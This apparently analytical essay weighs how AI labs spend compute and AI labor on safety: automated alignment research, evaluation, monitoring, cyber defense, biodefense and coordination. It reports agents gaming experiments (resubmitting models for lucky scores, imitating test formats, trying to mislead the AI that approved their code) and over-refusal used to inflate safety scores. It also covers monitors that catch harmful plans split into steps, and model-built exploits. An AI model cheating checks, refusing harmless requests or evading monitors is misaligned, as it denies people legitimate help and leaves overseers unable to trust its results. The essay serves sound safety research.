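Suppose two laboratories each have 100 units of compute and use 60 for research and 40 for customers. The first reports that 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, which is 3.6 units. The second reports a 20 percent overhead for monitoring, so it uses 2 units if it monitors 10 units of work and 8 if it monitors 40. The second laboratory's percentage is more than three times as high, but the compute it uses could be lower or higher than the first's. Its figure also leaves out its alignment research, and the first laboratory's figure may leave out monitoring of customer conversations.

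Staff numbers have the same problem. A laboratory that assigns 100 people to safety but gives them old chips, which OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team, may do less safety work than one that assigns 30 people and gives them everything they ask for.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) has published any figure for the share it gives to safety. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the institute estimates the computing power that these three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic use for research and for running models, including rented chips. If Google DeepMind published a percentage measured the same way as Anthropic's, these estimates would help to convert both into amounts of compute. Amounts matter more than percentages for working out how many safety experiments a laboratory can run. A company that uses three times as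 much research compute as its rival could give safety half the rival's percentage and still run 50% more safety experiments.

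## What does more AI labor buy in alignment research and in evaluation?

More safety experiments reduce risk only if they produce useful results and someone can recognize them as useful. In alignment research, copies of a model propose training methods, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. In evaluation, they write tests for a new model, simulate its users and read logs of its behavior. Studies from 2026 suggest that AI labor achieves a great deal in alignment research when a program can score each attempt, and much less when an expert has to judge it.

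### Research that a program can score

In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It resembles the problem people will face when they supervise AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports progress on a scale from 0, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on known methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 in five more days and cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a copy worked.

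The agents' best method did less well elsewhere, scoring 0.94 on math problems but 0.47 on coding. It brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, so the trial may have been too small to show a gain. But the company also concluded that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and datasets they work with.

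A broader study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models:

- sycophancy, or caving to a user's mistaken opinion
- deception, or stating under pressure what the model privately knows to be false
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
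- concealing uncertainty
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the way someone measures success

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short description of a training method and submitted its code to another copy of Opus 4.8, which checked it against rules that banned, for example, training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program tested the trained model and posted its score where the other four agents could see it and build on it.

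Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

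The agents had to preserve the model's other abilities, but the check for this was coarse and could miss a drop of about 11 points in math, general knowledge or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. They had worked in the field for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

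The people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities.

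Anthropic's summary says that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and that human researchers closed 20 percent. The human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal for deception. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that agents can try far more ideas than people can, at much lower cost. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

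In a separate comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. So on problems of this kind, people may add little by suggesting where to start. People were still essential to the scoring, because Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each test.

### Where the returns fall off

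The agents made most of their progress early. Averaged over the ten failures, they reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues then gave 12 agents a week to fix ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The agents found their best method on the third day, and none of the 112 they submitted over the next 80 hours was better.

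Later gains on these tests may also reflect less real improvement in safety. To check this, Chen and colleagues had another AI hold open-ended conversations with the trained models and rate their worst behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, almost all of the improvement came by the middle of the rankings. Chen and colleagues rated only four methods for each of the two failures, and they say that returns may be slowing rather than stopping. But if the pattern holds, the second half of the agents' work on these tests made the models almost no safer.

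More varied tests seem to help more than more attempts at the same ones. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection test, its winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test and 2 percent on another, and lowered the score on a third test. Making a model refuse more requests is another easy way to raise its safety score. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected a method that scored 48.0 because it made the model refuse harmless requests too often. The best method they accepted scored 21.6.

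Experiments cost more as the models get larger. In the small runs, training 150 methods took about 75 chip-hours, or $150 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, compared with $960 to run five agents for 48 hours. In the week-long runs, each of the 12 agents had eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 16,000 chip-hours in all. These would cost $32,000 at the same price, compared with about $8,000 for the agents' own time. Extra agents in the larger runs would therefore need extra chips for their experiments.

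Chen and colleagues expect this problem to get worse. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so experiments on them would also have to run for days. Capability research gets faster feedback, so alignment research could fall behind even with the same number of agents.

Agents also need access to the newest model. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The improved version closed 65 percent of the gap, and the version that Anthropic released closed 72 percent. This is the closest test so far of the plan to have one generation of AI align the next. But it measured only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. Only Anthropic could have run the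 trial, because no one else had the early version.

### Research that needs judgment

Most alignment problems do not come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do without one. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question, close to alignment research, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model has changed from what the model is used to. For each question, an Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate chip time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

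The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all of the engineering, debugging rented chips, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished papers, although nine of the 11 coauthors who gave a prediction beforehand had expected errors that the agents could not fix. But the agents lacked judgment about which experiments would answer the question. They tested good initial ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results disappointed and settled for negative findings. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five.

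More compute would probably not have saved these papers. Both agents finished with over half their credits unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra weeks would have helped. When an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the questions, the result was no better. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left when it began testing its chosen idea on a larger scale. More thinking at each step did help. In trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the papers were worse, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't think them worth sending to the authors.

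Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them stricter. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this bias. The researchers released the reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

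Anthropic suggested after its April experiment that volume might make up for a lack of research taste, since agents can try so many ideas that some will work. This depends on being able to identify the ideas that worked, which Anthropic's studies did with a test score. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents AI reviewers instead. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Anthropic said that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

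### Testing a model once

Some evaluations end once the laboratory has its answer. For example, a laboratory that tested a new model's ability to write malware before release would not have to repeat the test until the model changed. Such tests can be fairly cheap. *PBT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents find bugs in software, cost $2,288 in fees for 4,800 runs across eight models, or about 48 cents a run. Harder tests cost more because the agents take more steps. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one set of programming tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models.

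Running 20 tests at $2,200 each on 12 successive versions of a model would cost $528,000, or about 0.15 percent of the $350 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026. Tests that run for days would cost far more, but benchmarks like these would not use up a large company's safety budget.

More compute makes evaluation results more certain, but with diminishing returns. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many test questions, and halving it again takes 16 times as many as at the start. Large samples matter most for detecting rare failures. Chen and colleagues rated each version of their larger models on 548 conversations. If a model misbehaved in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one case. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take around 30,000 conversations.

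However much compute is available, people still have to write new tests, or at least check them. Chen and colleagues point out that tests become too easy as models improve and that no test exists for a failure nobody has noticed. Evaluating skills that a program can't score takes the most human time. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because each review took experts days. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

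### Monitoring for as long as the model runs

Monitoring a model takes compute for as long as the model is in use, because every new conversation or task adds something to check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a system for finding agents that break their instructions. The system used about 35,000 tokens to extract the rules from the instructions for one type of task, which it did once, and then made about nine model calls for every log it checked. At that rate, a company with a million logs would need about nine million calls to check them.

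The price of each check depends on how much the monitor reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates it by adding the cost of the tokens a monitor reads to the cost of the tokens it writes. If an agent produces 100 messages of 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole record after every message reads about 2.5 million. Rereading makes it easier to spot a harmful plan that the agent has split into innocent-looking steps. Reading the whole record once at the end would also reveal the plan, and would take only 50,000 tokens, but the agent would already have carried it out.

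Detectors that use a model's internal activity, like the ones in OpenAI's system, can need much less compute because the model produces that activity anyway. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counted only the detector's own small calculations as its compute use, while a monitor that reads text needed a full pass through a separate model. This advantage depends on access to the model being monitored. When conversations had to be replayed through a different model to obtain the activity, the monitors that read text were generally more accurate on full responses. A laboratory can therefore monitor its own models with less compute than most outsiders would need.

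Few measurements of the total overhead exist. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a set of security tools added 28.4 percent to LLaMA-2-13B's response time, including 9 percentage points from screening for harmful content. The model is small and dates from 2023, and the same tools would add a smaller percentage to the response time of a much larger one. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats an estimate that evaluation can take 10 to 15 percent of what an organization spends on running models, but doesn't measure it. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead falls between these figures. All three measure different things, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

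At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring could easily use more compute than all other safety work. Take the invented company with 1,000 units of compute, of which 450 serve customers and 50 go to safety. If it monitored all customer use within those 450 units, 375 would do the customers' work and 75 would monitor it, which is one and a half times the safety share. If the company grew eightfold with the same split, monitoring would take 600 units, while a test that needed five units per model would still need five.

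Additional compute for monitoring brings smaller returns once the monitor covers nearly everything. According to IT Brief UK, less than 0.1 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents falls outside its monitoring. More compute there can hardly widen the coverage, but it can support a stronger monitor that misses less or raises fewer false alarms for people to review.

### The cost of checking

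Chen and colleagues knew that their agents might cheat, but could use them because the work was easy to check. They kept the test data under a separate user account that the agents could not read, used a separate program for scoring, and had AI monitors read the code. Afterward, they searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4 percent), none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In the others, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the AI that approved the code.

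Having people spend half an hour checking each of the 1,601 methods would have taken about 800 hours and cost $120,000 at $150 an hour. Running the agents cost less than $10,000, excluding chips for the experiments. The automatic checks made the research affordable, but they may fail if a model tries harder to cheat. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts to cheat in its written reasoning, which later models may not do.

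Conceptual work has no equivalent check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is dangerous even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Many alignment research tasks are hard for people to define and supervise, so agents may make errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The laboratory would then wrongly believe it had aligned its next model. One of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned contains an error of this type. The agent tried a few signals, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, saw at once that this did not follow, but he had spent months on the question.

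Suppose a laboratory has ten experts who can each spend 20 hours a week reviewing AI work, or 200 hours a week in total. They review two kinds of result. One is the winning method from a run like those of Chen and colleagues, where five agents work for 48 hours and a program ranks their attempts. The other is a research paper that takes one agent six days to write, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The review times are assumptions.

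| Result | Agent time for each | Expert review for each | Most that ten experts can review in a week | Copies needed to produce that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning method from a scored run | 240 hours | 4 hours | 50 | 71 |
| Open-ended research paper | 144 hours | 16 hours | 12.5 | 11 |

If the experts review only papers, 11 copies running around the clock write enough to fill their time. With 1,000 copies, the laboratory would produce almost 1,170 papers a week and the experts would still read 12 or 13, about 1 percent of them. Cutting the review time to eight hours per paper would double the number they read.

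An AI reviewer that discarded bad papers would help even more. Suppose 5 percent of the papers are good. If the experts read 12.5 papers a week at random, they would find about 0.6 good ones. If an AI reviewer first discarded 80 percent of the papers without losing any good ones, a quarter of the rest would be good, and the experts would find about three a week. Producing enough papers for this would take 54 copies instead of 11, so better checking would also make more compute useful.

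Nobody has yet shown that an AI reviewer can do this. The reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the experiment couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. To find out, the laboratory would have to take its experts off other work to grade a set of papers that includes good ones. These experts also check new tests and investigate monitoring alarms. If alarms took 50 of their 200 hours a week, they could review only nine papers instead of 12.5, however many chips the laboratory gave to alignment research.

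## What does more AI labor buy in defense and in coordination?

Researchers inside a laboratory can use a good alignment result once they have checked it. In defense, people outside the laboratory usually have to act on the result first. A report of a security hole protects nobody until someone fixes the software and its users install the fix, and a vaccine design is useless until a factory makes the doses. Coordination needs at least two parties to agree, and they may distrust each other. In both defense and coordination, more copies of a model can make one step hundreds of times faster while barely shortening the whole job.

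### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and report it to the code's maintainers. The maintainers then write and publish a repair, called a patch, and users install it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could search for flaws before attackers did. Anthropic's progress report on the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said in May that security work used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch the ones that AI found.

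Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the state of this work on November 2. The table's last two rows come from a separate ledger, so it does not follow one group of flaws from start to finish.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
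| Outside reviewers examined it | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic disclosed a flaw to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| Anthropic recorded a fix | 217 |

Between August 26 and November 2, reviewers examined 1,368 candidate flaws, or about 20 a day. At that rate, they would need more than four years to examine the 31,590 still waiting. Running more copies of Mythos to search for flaws would only lengthen the queue.

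*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the findings "underwhelming". The 217 fixes are about 0.6 percent of the candidates, but most candidates had yet to reach a reviewer. The fixes are also only 4 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches, or 12 percent of the disclosed flaws. The reason for the difference is unclear. In May, Anthropic had warned that it probably undercounted fixes because maintainers patch some flaws without announcing them.

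Maintainers are short of time. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic launched a free, opt-in scanner that sends maintainers reports that no person has reviewed. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. Sending unreviewed reports clears Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers.

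Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analyzed 34 of them by early November, and 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault. Outside reviewers, by contrast, found that 94 percent of the flaws they examined were real. cURL is only one project, and security researchers have searched its code many times, so it may contain few flaws that are easy to find. The 94 percent also includes duplicates, which waste almost as much of a maintainer's time as false alarms do. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, 1,654 were duplicates.

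Publishing a patch helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In a test on 18 Firefox patches, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, Mythos Preview built eight working attacks in about 12 hours. It finished the first within an hour of the patch appearing in the public code, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired browser to users. On Windows, it reproduced 18 of 21 flaws in under six hours for about $2,200. A faster supply of patches can therefore leave organizations that are slow to install them worse off. Firefox updates itself, but a water utility may have to schedule a shutdown before it can update the software that runs its pumps.

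### Companies that fix their own code

The same AI labor produces far more repairs when one organization controls every step. Anthropic, for example, says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur reports Amodei's claim that this number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry, and Birchtree's *AI thinks different* reports higher numbers from other companies. Anthropic's total is self-reported, and "security issues" may cover anything from a serious hole to a careless setting, so the total doesn't show how much safer the systems became.

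Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a new Anthropic security product. That is several times as many fixes as Anthropic has confirmed in open-source software after seven months with a stronger model. The flaws differed in kind and severity, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to businesses repairing their own code.

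Owning the code also lets a company hand some of the checking to AI. Anthropic's security engineers used to review the design of every new internal project. Anthropic says Claude took over much of this work, which saved most of the team's time. Once the engineers trusted Claude's assessments, they let teams approve their own projects if it rated the risk low enough. A volunteer who has never worked with the model has less reason to trust it, and would be responsible for any patch that broke someone's software.

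### How Anthropic rationed Mythos

Project Glasswing is the clearest case so far of a company allocating a scarce model to defense. At the launch in April, Anthropic gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to about 40 other organizations responsible for critical software, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic held the model back from everyone else because it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Chips may also have been scarce, but Anthropic would have restricted access even if it had plenty of them.

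Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and pledged another $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security. Without the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Even at these prices, which presumably exceed the cost of the chips, the credits equal only about 1 percent of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in donations, although maintainers needed time more than they needed reports. The credits could also pay for AI-written patches, but someone still has to accept them.

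In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in healthcare, energy and other sectors to Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) quotes Anthropic's expectation that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That gave defenders a head start ending between December 2026 and June 2027. The industry usually publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, so that users have time to update. A flaw a partner found in the fifth month of a six-month head start could therefore still be unpatched when the head start ended. Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027.

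The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, while Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found 5,500 between April and October. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. The data came from 33 reports, and organizations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The partners' count also doesn't show how many flaws they repaired. When Anthropic launched a broader cyber defense effort in October, it said the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

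The restriction on Mythos probably did more to keep attackers from using it to build working attacks than to give defenders a unique search tool. In the Firefox test, Mythos triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and turned eight of them into working attacks, while the public model Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and turned only two into working attacks. This suggests that Mythos had a larger advantage in attacking than in finding flaws. Some critics doubt that the restriction mattered much. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* mentions a paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the same flaws under controlled conditions. Rediscovering a flaw is easier than finding it for the first time, but the criticism is partly right, since attackers could also use public models.

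Since October Anthropic has sorted applicants into three tiers. Defense covers work such as analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins, Red Team adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, and Specialized is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government vet the Specialized group together. To test the tiers, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multistage attacks, with five attempts at each. For users outside the program, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first request. In the Defense tier they blocked 46 of 50, and the other four succeeded. In the Red Team tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, about the same success rate as with no safeguards. The test measured whether the tiers stopped attacks, but defenders also need to know how often the safeguards interrupt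 legitimate work.

Anthropic is also trying a form of early access inside the company. For 14 days, it bans using a new frontier model for capability research, but allows security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. How much this helps depends on whether safety staff also get the chips to run the model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's, though still restricted. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks, such as testing a network by attacking it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that in June OpenAI added tools for writing patches, arguing that fixing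 flaws had become harder than finding them.

Many organizations that need protection have nobody who could use a frontier cyber model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which security firms such as CrowdStrike and consultancies such as Accenture use the models on their customers' behalf. The customers don't get access themselves, so OpenAI has to vet one firm instead of thousands of clients. The firms also know their customers' systems and can help deploy patches. But this arrangement favors organizations that can already afford a security firm.

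OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in September to subsidized access, training and technical support, and aimed for defenders to use it within six months. Priority goes to water systems, electric grids, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Spread over 10,000 organizations, the money would come to $100,000 each. OpenAI doesn't state the commitment in chip-hours, and part of it pays for people. Earlier, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, with access and technical help. Teams used the support to review code, write patches and confirm that the patches worked without interrupting the water supply.

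Anthropic began with organizations whose software many others depend on, where a single fix can protect billions of users. But firms like Microsoft and Apple could have paid for the model themselves, so some of the credits probably paid for work that would have happened anyway. OpenAI's September program instead favors defenders who could not pay. A repair at one small water utility protects only one town, but it might never happen without help. The best allocation would favor widely used software that nobody has money to maintain, including much open-source code, where the scarce resource is maintainers' time.

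### Who pays for cyber defense

A laboratory gains directly from fixing its own systems, often within weeks, so it already has enough reason to pay for the work. Partners gain from fixing their own products, and many would buy the AI labor at full price. Open-source repairs benefit everyone who uses the code, including the laboratory's rivals, and the benefits can take months to appear. Anthropic has some reason to pay for these repairs because its own infrastructure runs on open-source software, but it receives only a small part of the benefit.

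Subsidies also serve the companies that offer them. Free credits win customers, and a laboratory that sells a powerful model will face blame if criminals use a similar one to shut down a hospital. OpenAI offers verified government bodies Daybreak Blue at half price, and its motive may be generosity, marketing or both. These motives are enough to start a program but may not sustain it once customers want the same chips. OpenAI's commitment was for six months. Old water systems will still need repairs after that, and governments could pay for longer support.

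### Biological defense

Defending against an engineered virus depends more on physical work. Some steps are mostly cognitive, such as recognizing an unfamiliar virus in genetic data, designing a vaccine or drug against it, and planning who should get the first doses. Others happen in laboratories, clinics and factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, including computational biology, much more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development.

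Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine illustrates the difference. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled its design on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorized it on December 18. The largest trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, began only in late July, and researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the vaccinated group with the rest.

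If AI can do the work that takes up a fraction f of a job's duration, and does it s times faster, the job takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original duration. Designing Moderna's vaccine took 2 of the 342 days between the genome and the authorization, so f was about 0.006, and even an instant design would have left more than 99 percent of the wait. Better planning can save more time. Manufacturers saved months by making doses before the trials had finished, at the risk of having to throw them away. AI labor could look for more steps to overlap, choose trial sites and draft applications to regulators. If that had removed 60 days, it would have saved 30 times as much time as an instant design, but people would still have had to run the trial.

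The design took only two days because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI labor could do similar work in advance, proposing vaccines for each family of viruses that might cause a pandemic. Laboratories would then have to test the proposals on animals and people, and their testing capacity would limit how many designs were worth producing.

Measured results for AI in biology mostly concern skills that would help attackers as well as defenders. IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, notes in a 2026 report that current models can design working virus genomes and do significantly better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. A vaccine developer could use the troubleshooting skill every day, but answering questions correctly doesn't necessarily mean producing a vaccine sooner.

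IFP also warns that some areas may favor attackers, because defenders can't develop or distribute countermeasures in time. Releasing a virus and developing a countermeasure both take laboratory work, but the defender also needs clinical trials, regulatory approval and doses for millions of people. Faster AI progress makes this worse by leaving defenders less time to prepare.

Even at Moderna's pace, a vaccine program that began on the first day of a 12-month crunch time would finish near the end of it. Defenses that need no medical trials could arrive sooner. AI copies might design better masks, air filters or sensors, but factories would still have to make them and someone would have to buy them. More of the useful AI labor in biodefense therefore comes before crunch time, when models are weaker but there is still time for lab work and manufacturing.

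Laboratories have little reason to pay for defenses against a future pandemic. Everyone would benefit, but perhaps only a government preparing a stockpile would buy a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist. The payoff would take at least a year and might never come. A laboratory has more reason to pay for filters that stop its own model from helping to build a weapon, because it would bear much of the blame for an attack that used its model. Those filters are useful, but they don't prevent an attacker from using a rival's unfiltered model.

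### Verification, negotiation and official decisions

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Governments or companies that agreed to limits would need ways to check that the others were complying. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI, lead a consortium with industry to build such tools. Its plan includes test sites for AI hardware, prize competitions and a data center whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Much of this work would be software engineering, which AI already does well, though IFP does not present its plan as a use of AI labor.

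The best evidence that AI could help here comes from cyber defense. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that let it forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An arms-control scheme might also rely on cryptography, for example by having data centers sign their records of what their chips did so that inspectors could detect any later change. Copies of a model like Mythos Preview could search the scheme's software for similar flaws before anyone relied on it, though finding none would not prove that the scheme was sound. The other side could run the same search and keep its findings secret, so each government would want its own.

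Whether both sides trust the AI matters more in coordination than in the other safety uses. An American laboratory may have good evidence that its model is honest, but Chinese officials have no reason to accept that evidence. AI labor is therefore most useful where both sides can inspect what it produces, such as a draft agreement or the code of a monitoring device. If a model concluded from secret data that a country was cheating, the accused government could reject the conclusion.

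*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that people begin building and testing AI tools for making deals and advising decision-makers before rapid AI progress begins. A negotiation tool could privately learn what each side cares about and look for terms both could accept. Its designers would have to make sure it didn't reveal one side's limits to the other.

Human schedules also limit how much faster negotiations could go. The same work describes a hypothetical century of history compressed into ten years, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. If AI speeds up technology tenfold and people still think and meet at the usual pace, it is much as if officials were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

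A negotiation might take 20 rounds, with delegations spending two days drafting each text and 12 days getting their governments' approval, for a total of 280 days. If AI reduced the drafting time to nothing, the negotiation would still last 240 days. If AI instead helped the sides find better terms, so that they needed only ten rounds, it would last 140 days with no faster drafting. In this example, finding terms that governments will approve matters more than writing quickly. Experienced diplomats could test whether AI reduces the number of rounds by holding mock negotiations with and without its help.

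Officials could also use AI labor domestically to read incident reports, forecast what the next model might do and compare policies. IFP says policymakers are poorly equipped to measure, understand and forecast progress in automated AI research. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and wants the center to advise senior officials directly. Using AI to inform policy creates a conflict of interest when the advice concerns the company that built the model. A government would need some way to check for bias, such as putting the same question to models from several companies and to its own experts.

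A good agreement benefits everyone, including rivals and countries that contributed nothing. The benefits arrive late, because the parties must first negotiate, ratify and start inspections, and they may never arrive if one major country refuses to sign. A laboratory that used compute on coordination would give up that compute immediately for an agreement that might limit its own research. It still has one strong reason to do so, which is that a company that wants to slow down but fears losing ground to rivals gains a great deal from an agreement that binds all of them. Amodei has made international coordination part of his plan. But such a company also has an interest in the agreement's rules, so governments might hesitate to accept its donated AI labor.

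## Which safety use should come first, and should the order change as AI improves?

A laboratory that has set aside AI labor for safety still has to decide which work to use it for first. People who have proposed an order mostly agree on what work would be useful, but disagree about what will go wrong first, how long the useful period will last, and how much AI can do before people have to step in.

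### What Cotra would use AI labor for

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that people have often used a technology to deal with the problems it caused. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, for example, but the police got cars too. She would use AI the same way, though the window for doing so might last only a year.

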